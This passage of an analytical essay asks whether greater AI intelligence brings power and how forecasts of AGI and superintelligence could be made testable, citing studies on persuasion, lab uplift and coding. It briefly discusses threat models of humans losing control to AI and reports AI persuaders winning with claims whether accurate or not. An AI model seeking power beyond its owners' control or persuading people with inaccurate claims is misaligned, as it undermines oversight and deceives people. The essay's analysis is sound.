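Here, intelligence means skill at cognitive tasks, and power means the ability to change things in the outside world. As Patel noticed, a definition of intelligence broad enough to include power would settle in advance whether more intelligence brings more power, but with a narrow one researchers can look for evidence. A system that outscored every expert on every test would have shown only that it could solve the problems people gave it, not that it could also end a disease or seize control of a government.

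### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the debate about AI confuses capability with power. In a passage from their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they blame the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence for muddled reasoning, and they split intelligence into capability and power. A chess program that beats every human is highly capable, but it cannot affect anything outside the game, so it has far less power than an official of average ability who can close a port.

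Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and human jobs to consist increasingly of directing and supervising AI. One of their reasons, as Velikov summarises it in *AI as Normal Technology*, is that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but can do far more with better tools, and AI may become another of those tools.

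Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with those who fear superintelligence about whether greater capability leads to greater power. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes a diagram in their essay that compares two accounts of how humans might lose control. In one, more capable AI more or less inevitably becomes more powerful, so safety depends on controlling very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and they look for safety in the institutions and incentives that determine how much power a system gets. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a "long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society.

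The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that people will keep the power. A company that lets an AI system approve its payments has given it some power, even if the system never sought any. dkalish expects profit and US-China rivalry to help AI overcome practical obstacles faster. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of the division of labour to "superintelligent" AI, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually understand it. Readers who find the concept coherent will get little reassurance from their account.

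### The budget of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is often cited to show that great achievements require much more than intelligence. It gathered many of the world's best physicists in a laboratory at Los Alamos. According to *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, of which $74 million, or 4%, went to Los Alamos. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and a single uranium plant cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos.

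Wellerstein uses the same point to explain why Germany never came close to a bomb. German physicists made some mistakes but were not far behind scientifically. Germany did not turn their understanding into an industrial programme. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to make the bomb but could not have made it alone.

Work that accounts for a small share of the cost can still be indispensable, as the first half of Oppenheimer's remark implies. Much of the other spending paid for thinking too. Wellerstein says that the really hard problems were in chemistry, metallurgy and the engineering of the plants, so Los Alamos's 4% share of the cost understates how much intelligence the project used.

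Better knowledge can also replace some spending. The project spent $27 million on heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in its reactors. If its scientists had been certain that graphite would work, they could have skipped those plants, but this would have saved only 1.4% of the total cost. A much more intelligent team might have found a far cheaper way to make the uranium. The budget shows what people in the 1940s needed, so we can't use it to work out how much industry a superintelligence would need.

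### Individuals, nations and copies

Physicists do not run the world, which suggests that intelligence gives individuals little power. The economist Garett Jones thinks it has larger effects in groups. In Instituto Strom's *Hive Mind* (2018), an interviewer cites Jones's 2008 research, in which one more IQ point appears to raise a person's wages by about 1% but a nation's output by about 6%. Jones calls this contrast the "Paradox of IQ". If these percentages compound, ten more points would raise a person's wages by about 10% and a nation's output by about 79%.

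Jones attributes most of the difference to the benefits people get from one another's intelligence. Collins, in *Jones on IQ and productivity*, lists some proposed mechanisms, including that more intelligent people tend to be more patient, so they save more, and that they cooperate better. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel thinks that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire.

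If Jones is right, the physicists' lack of power is weak evidence about how much power AI would have, because many coordinated copies of a system resemble a society more than a person. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

Jones's figures probably reflect some influence of wealth on IQ, since rich countries can afford better schools, food and medical care, all of which raise test scores. Many of the national IQ averages also come from small or unrepresentative samples. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *A Swarm of Thoughts on Hive Mind*, points out that IQ tracks job performance much more closely than it tracks income. He suggests that egalitarian norms narrow differences in pay within a country but not between countries. If each IQ point made a worker 3% more productive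 but raised pay by only 1%, the effect on national output would be twice the effect on individual output, not six times.

The comparison with copies also has weaknesses. A nation has land, courts and machinery, while copies of an AI system start with whatever their owner provides. Copies with the same goal might cooperate more easily than people do, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes. If they work for a company, their success first increases the company's power. The AI gains power of its own only to the extent that the company can no longer stop or overrule it.

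### Out-arguing the experts

Authority and trust depend partly on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with highly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

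The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. The AI systems won mainly by writing more text in less time. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Even after practising against the AI and studying its methods, the debaters lost by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over these coached debaters disappeared.

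The average number of checkable claims per conversation predicted how persuasive each group of persuaders was, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Under an achievement definition, the AI's advantage would count as intelligence, but someone who uses "intelligence" to mean insight might attribute it to fast writing.

Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing a vote or handing over savings.

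Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

The researchers also supplied the audience, who had agreed to take part in a paid study. The opinion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, a persuader needs accounts, contact details and people willing to keep reading. Organisations that already have these would benefit most. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

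### Beginners in a laboratory

Physical work is a harder test, because good advice doesn't give someone manual skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

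Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

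Part of the difficulty was that the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. More capable models might make fewer such mistakes. But both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos show how to hold and move equipment, which is hard to learn from even accurate text.

The trial measured what beginners could do with mid-2025 AI models, so it doesn't show what later models would add. It also provides little evidence about an AI system that could direct skilled technicians or operate robots.

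### More code, but not more use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, through a whole production process. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

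The tools were autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three, where 1 is the level without them.

| Stage of production | Level with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
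| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two contribute equally at the start, their model implies this formula for one stage of production:

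output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that AI supplies, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, but increasing A without limit raises it by only 26%, because H stays the same. Better AI would exceed this limit only by taking over some of the human work or making each hour of it more productive.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

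A 30% rise in releases is still a large gain for a single technology. But these tools provided fast, cheap programming at a level humans could already reach, so the study is better evidence about the effects of making intelligence plentiful than of making it greater.

### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits would apply even to a system with unlimited access to money and people. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics, time, observation, computation and logic, and conclude that superintelligence could not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

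No signal travels faster than light. A message takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a mind spread across Earth and Mars would wait at least six minutes for a reply from one planet to the other. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Today's computers are very far from that limit. If each of the 10²⁶ operations in a very large training run erased a thousand bits, the minimum would be about 80 kilowatt-hours. One AI chip that draws 700 watts uses that much in about five days, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks.

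The time that experiments take is a more immediate constraint. Weather, living organisms and economies are too complicated to simulate precisely, so researchers have to wait for some results. Suppose a trial of a cancer drug takes five years and one candidate in ten works. A researcher who tests candidates one at a time will need 50 years on average to find a drug that works. One who could always pick the right candidate first would need five years. A company rich enough to test many candidates at once could also expect to finish in about five years, so money can sometimes substitute for intelligence. No amount of intelligence would speed up the trial as designed, but a better researcher might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result, which could make a shorter trial possible.

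Incomplete observation limits prediction in a similar way. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. An intelligent forecaster could choose better measurements but could not use information that nobody had collected.

Limits on computation usually describe the hardest cases. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ round trips through 60 towns, far too many to check one by one. Yet software can find excellent routes through thousands of towns, because it doesn't need to examine every possibility. Similarly, no program can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer can often prove that a particular one will.

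These limits rule out omnipotence because a single task that a system cannot do is enough to show that it isn't omnipotent. Ruling out a particular feat requires showing that the feat itself would break one of the limits. For example, the nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so no probe launched today could send back pictures from it in less than 8.4 years. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a cure for ageing, which Genewein and colleagues give as an example of a feat that the known limits neither permit nor forbid.

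### Where skill has turned into results

So far, intelligence has produced results most easily where the product is information, such as a mathematical proof, which is complete once someone has written and checked it. A program is useful only if people review, release and adopt it, and the gains at those stages have been much smaller. AI persuasion has changed opinions and small donations, but mostly for a short time. The laboratory trial found no clear increase in finished work.

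Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in a News India Times column that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. He says it helps less with cancer because living systems take years to respond. He compares the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River because his models didn't scale. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and beat him.

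Clear feedback explains the difference between coding and cancer research well, but it explains persuasion poorly. Mukunda lists writing among the tasks that lack clear feedback, yet general-purpose chatbots beat experts at persuading people in writing. The chatbots' advantage was speed, which they could use because the participants were already reading.

Mukunda also expects the power that intelligence brings to level off because discoveries get harder. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chips kept improving because companies hired those researchers, and AI could supply many more. Extra researchers help less when data is scarce. Mukunda takes an example from Dario Amodei, who noted that particle physicists have plenty of theories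 but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligence might design a better accelerator, but governments would have to pay for it and building it would take years.

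## What a forecast of superintelligence must specify

A forecast of superintelligence has to specify what would happen by the predicted date. A system could outscore experts on tests years before it produced a finished medicine, so two people who agree about the pace of progress may still give very different dates if they are forecasting different events. Most published forecasts concern AGI, and comparing them shows how much the wording alone can change the date.

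### Two questions on one website

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. In October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general AI system" and November 2030 for the "first general AI system". In July, the medians had been August 2028 and October 2032.

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists the criteria for the weaker question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stronger question on another forecasting site, lists the criteria for the stronger one. Both questions require one integrated system to meet all the criteria, including a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

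| | "Weakly general AI system" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Exams | 90% on questions about ambiguous sentences, and the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section | 90% on average in MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
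| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a model Ferrari |

Leading models already do very well on exams and short programming problems, so the requirements to assemble a model car and hold a longer conversation probably account for much of the three-year gap. Someone who thinks of AGI as purely mental could say it had arrived even if robots still couldn't assemble the car.

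The weaker question also includes requirements that have little to do with ability. The system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Someone must also demonstrate the system, or its developers must credibly claim that it qualifies, so the median is partly a forecast of whether anyone will do either.

Metaculus users also estimate that superintelligence will follow weak AGI by 28.1 months. Added to September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the system that can build a model car. The two dates don't necessarily contradict each other, because only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and a superintelligence might lack manual dexterity. But the mismatch shows the risk of combining dates from questions with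 different criteria.

Much uncertainty remains even when the definition is fixed. The middle half of the forecast for the stronger question runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a much wider range than the gap between the two medians. Forecasts can also change quickly. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, The Decoder reported that the median for the stronger question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. The median for the weaker question has instead moved later. An earlier median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026, which has now passed.

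### Tasks, occupations and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition, in which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median probability that it does was 80%. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the experts' date for a 50% chance of AGI would be later than 2050.

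In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Perhaps respondents pictured a task as a short demonstration and an occupation as a surgeon's whole working life. Someone citing the survey could therefore report either of two dates 69 years apart, depending on which question they chose.

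The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones, including an automated coder that could replace all of a company's programmers, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally superintelligence. The early milestones make the forecast easier to check. If the automated coder arrives three years late, readers can doubt the date for superintelligence without waiting for it.

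The last milestone is harder to measure. A superintelligence must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If a median lawyer scores 50 out of 100 on some test and the best lawyer scores 90, a superintelligence would need 170, which is above the test's maximum. The definition works better in chess, where ratings have no maximum. If a typical grandmaster is rated 2,500 and the best player 2,850, a superintelligence would need a rating of 3,550. The strongest programs are rated near that, although they earn their ratings against other programs. Few other kinds of work have a scale with no maximum.

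### Definitions in charters, contracts and laws

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met this definition. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, and called for clearer milestones. The definition is unclear partly because it doesn't say how to measure "most". Suppose machines outperformed people at tasks that take up 60% of working hours but earn only 40% of wages. They would outperform people at most work if it were measured by hours, but not if it were measured by pay.

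OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a much more precise test, according to a December 2024 report by the news site The Information: OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that. But profit depends on prices, competitors and costs as well as ability, so a mediocre product with a billion customers might pass and a brilliant system that its owner gave away would fail. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

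Anthropic's forecast has no comparable test. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research was sceptical in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, but had to work out what the forecast would mean in practice before assessing it. METR's finding that Anthropic's staff still used its models mainly as assistants in autumn 2026 also suggests that the forecast will be wrong, but a defender could reply that a model used as an assistant may still have the abilities of a Nobel laureate.

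*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) offers a more detailed standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, vision and working memory, which are drawn from research on human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 about 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories.

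A system that was perfect at everything else but could not form a lasting memory would score 90%, though it would be a very poor employee. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) reduces this problem by combining ten scores with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. With equal weights, nine scores of 1 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.90 but a geometric mean of 0.63, and a single zero makes the result zero. Chojecki's ten scores also include physical skill and economic output, so the two scales could rank the same systems differently.

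A scale that ends at the level of an educated adult can't show whether a machine is superintelligent. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, uses the term for systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories want to prohibit the development of such systems until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The prohibition would have to take effect before anyone builds such a system, so it can't depend on testing a finished one.

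Two bills introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 partly deal with this by using training compute as a warning sign. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new government department had rules in place. The permanent ban would cover any AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under this definition, either intelligence or power is enough to make an AI superintelligent. A program that could only design a catastrophic virus might therefore qualify, even though it came nowhere near surpassing humans in most fields.

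The White House uses "superintelligence" in the sense furthest from its usual meaning. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term means the same as the old one in federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines artificial intelligence to cover machine-based systems that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. A service that recommends films seems to qualify, so under this definition superintelligence has existed for a long time.

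Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. Its main commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), concern the control and auditing of "frontier models" and don't define superintelligence. The separate order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). If companies adopt it, investors will learn nothing about what a product can do from a sentence such as "we sell super intelligence".

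### What the tests test

If a forecast defines superintelligence vaguely, people can keep arguing about whether it came true, but a precise definition can be met by a system that isn't superintelligent. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave the extreme case of a precise definition when he wrote in The New Republic in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a starting point for research, which later observations could extend. Taken as a complete definition, it equates a high score with intelligence, so nobody can object that a test missed some part of intelligence.

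A robot could meet Metaculus's model Ferrari criterion without having the general skill with objects that the criterion was supposed to detect. A developer might train it on thousands of construction kits until it could assemble the car perfectly, and it might still be unable to assemble a flat-pack wardrobe. Users of a very small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that the stronger question is too weak at 76%. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which brings back the vagueness that the criteria were meant to remove.

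Having an independent group choose the tasks after the developer has finished training is a better protection than judgement of that kind. The developer can't prepare for each task, so success is better evidence of ability at similar tasks. The group still has to say in advance what range of tasks it will choose from. Otherwise either side could complain afterwards that the selection was unfair.

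### A bet on ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a public bet in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Brundage cares only about the money, he should accept the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

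Some of the tasks involve understanding, such as following the plot of a new film or answering questions about a new novel. Others include writing accurate biographies and legal briefs, learning new video games within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human help.

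The bet is still open and has about a year left. OpenAI's machine-written mathematics, much of it with checkable proofs, is encouraging for Brundage on one task, although the bet requires AI to convert arbitrary proofs from the literature. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weaker evidence that AI can learn new games. Brundage can lose at most two tasks, so even if AI does the other seven, it must also do at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. Whether a manuscript is "Pulitzer-calibre" is a matter of taste, so the result could depend on the judges.

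The bet is still a far better forecast than most because it states its tasks and deadline, so neither man can add a task after seeing a new model. But it allows any kind of AI, so a win for Brundage would not be evidence that scaling alone had been enough. A win also would not require anything close to superintelligence, since Brundage could win with a system that fails at two of the tasks and at everything outside the list.

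### Turning the claim into a test

The forecast "Scaling alone will produce superintelligence by 2030" leaves almost every term undefined. Even "by 2030" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last. A supporter could make the claim testable as follows.

| Part of the claim | Specific version |
|---|---|
| Method | The complete method that a named developer uses on 31 December 2026, lodged with an auditor |
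| Scale | A training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times a run of 10²⁶ |
| Tasks | 20 new tasks in each of 20 fields of mental work, written after training ends |
| Human comparison | For each task, five leading specialists with a month, the internet and ordinary software, but no AI models |
| Pass mark | Judges who don't know which work is the machine's prefer it in at least 15 of the 20 tasks, in at least 19 of the 20 fields |
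| Deadline | 31 December 2030 |

The fields, which might range from structural engineering to fiction, must be public from the start. The system also gets a month for each task, and its computing may cost no more than the specialists' pay. Without that spending limit, a supporter could keep adding inference compute until something worked. The human side would take 2,000 months of expert work, or about 167 years, and cost $50 million at $300,000 a year for each expert.

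The requirement to keep the method fixed is the hardest to enforce. The developer may enlarge the model, gather more data by the same procedures and run the existing stages of training for longer, but may not add a new stage or a new kind of memory. Larger runs break down in new ways, so the developer will need to make some repairs. A reasonable rule is to allow any repair that leaves the results of a smaller run unchanged.

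If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer could increase it a hundredfold in just under three years. If the original run cost $500 million and hardware prices fall at the rate Genewein and colleagues use, the larger run would cost about $16 billion, though finding enough text may be harder than raising the money.

The forecast could fail because nobody completes the run in time, so a forecaster should give one probability that a developer completes it and another that the system passes if they do. If these are 50% and 10%, the probability of the whole forecast is 5%.

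A pass mark of "at least 15 out of 20" in practice requires a win rate of around 90%. If the results of different tasks are independent, a system that only matched the specialists, winning half its comparisons, would pass a given field by luck about 2% of the time. A system that won three in four would be very impressive, but it would pass a given field only about 62% of the time, and its chance of passing 19 fields would be less than 0.1%. One that won nine in ten would pass the whole test about 98% of the time. A supporter who thinks a 75% win rate is enough for superintelligence should therefore ask for a lower mark or more tasks.

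A completed run that passed 18 fields or fewer would refute this version of the claim. Smaller runs could provide earlier evidence against it. Suppose the 2026 system passes three fields and the supporter predicts ten after a tenfold increase in compute. If the larger system passed only four, the supporter would have to explain why the next tenfold increase should do so much better. Several such predictions also provide more evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than one does. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 140 comparable questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time.

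The looser readings of the claim need different rules. For scaling in the broad sense, the supporter would replace the frozen method with a list of permitted changes. For the claim that AI systems will find the missing methods, only AI systems could change the method, and the evaluators would need a way to measure the effect of those changes. Chojecki suggests comparing the revised system with a frozen copy. If the revised system's score rose from 60 to 75 while the frozen copy's rose from 60 to 65, perhaps because the second set of questions was easier, the revision would get credit for 10 points. Chojecki also proves that an agent that keeps improving itself fast enough eventually becomes superintelligent, but whether any real system will improve that fast still needs to be tested.

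After a failure, it would still be possible that a thousandfold increase would succeed or that the method of 2028 would do better. Supporters could reasonably move to either claim if they admitted that the old one was false. A pass would show that scaling the 2026 method had produced a system better than small teams of specialists at month-long projects in nearly every field tested. Many people would call that superintelligence. It would not meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years to provide the comparison, and month-long projects can't show how the system would handle a five-year drug trial.
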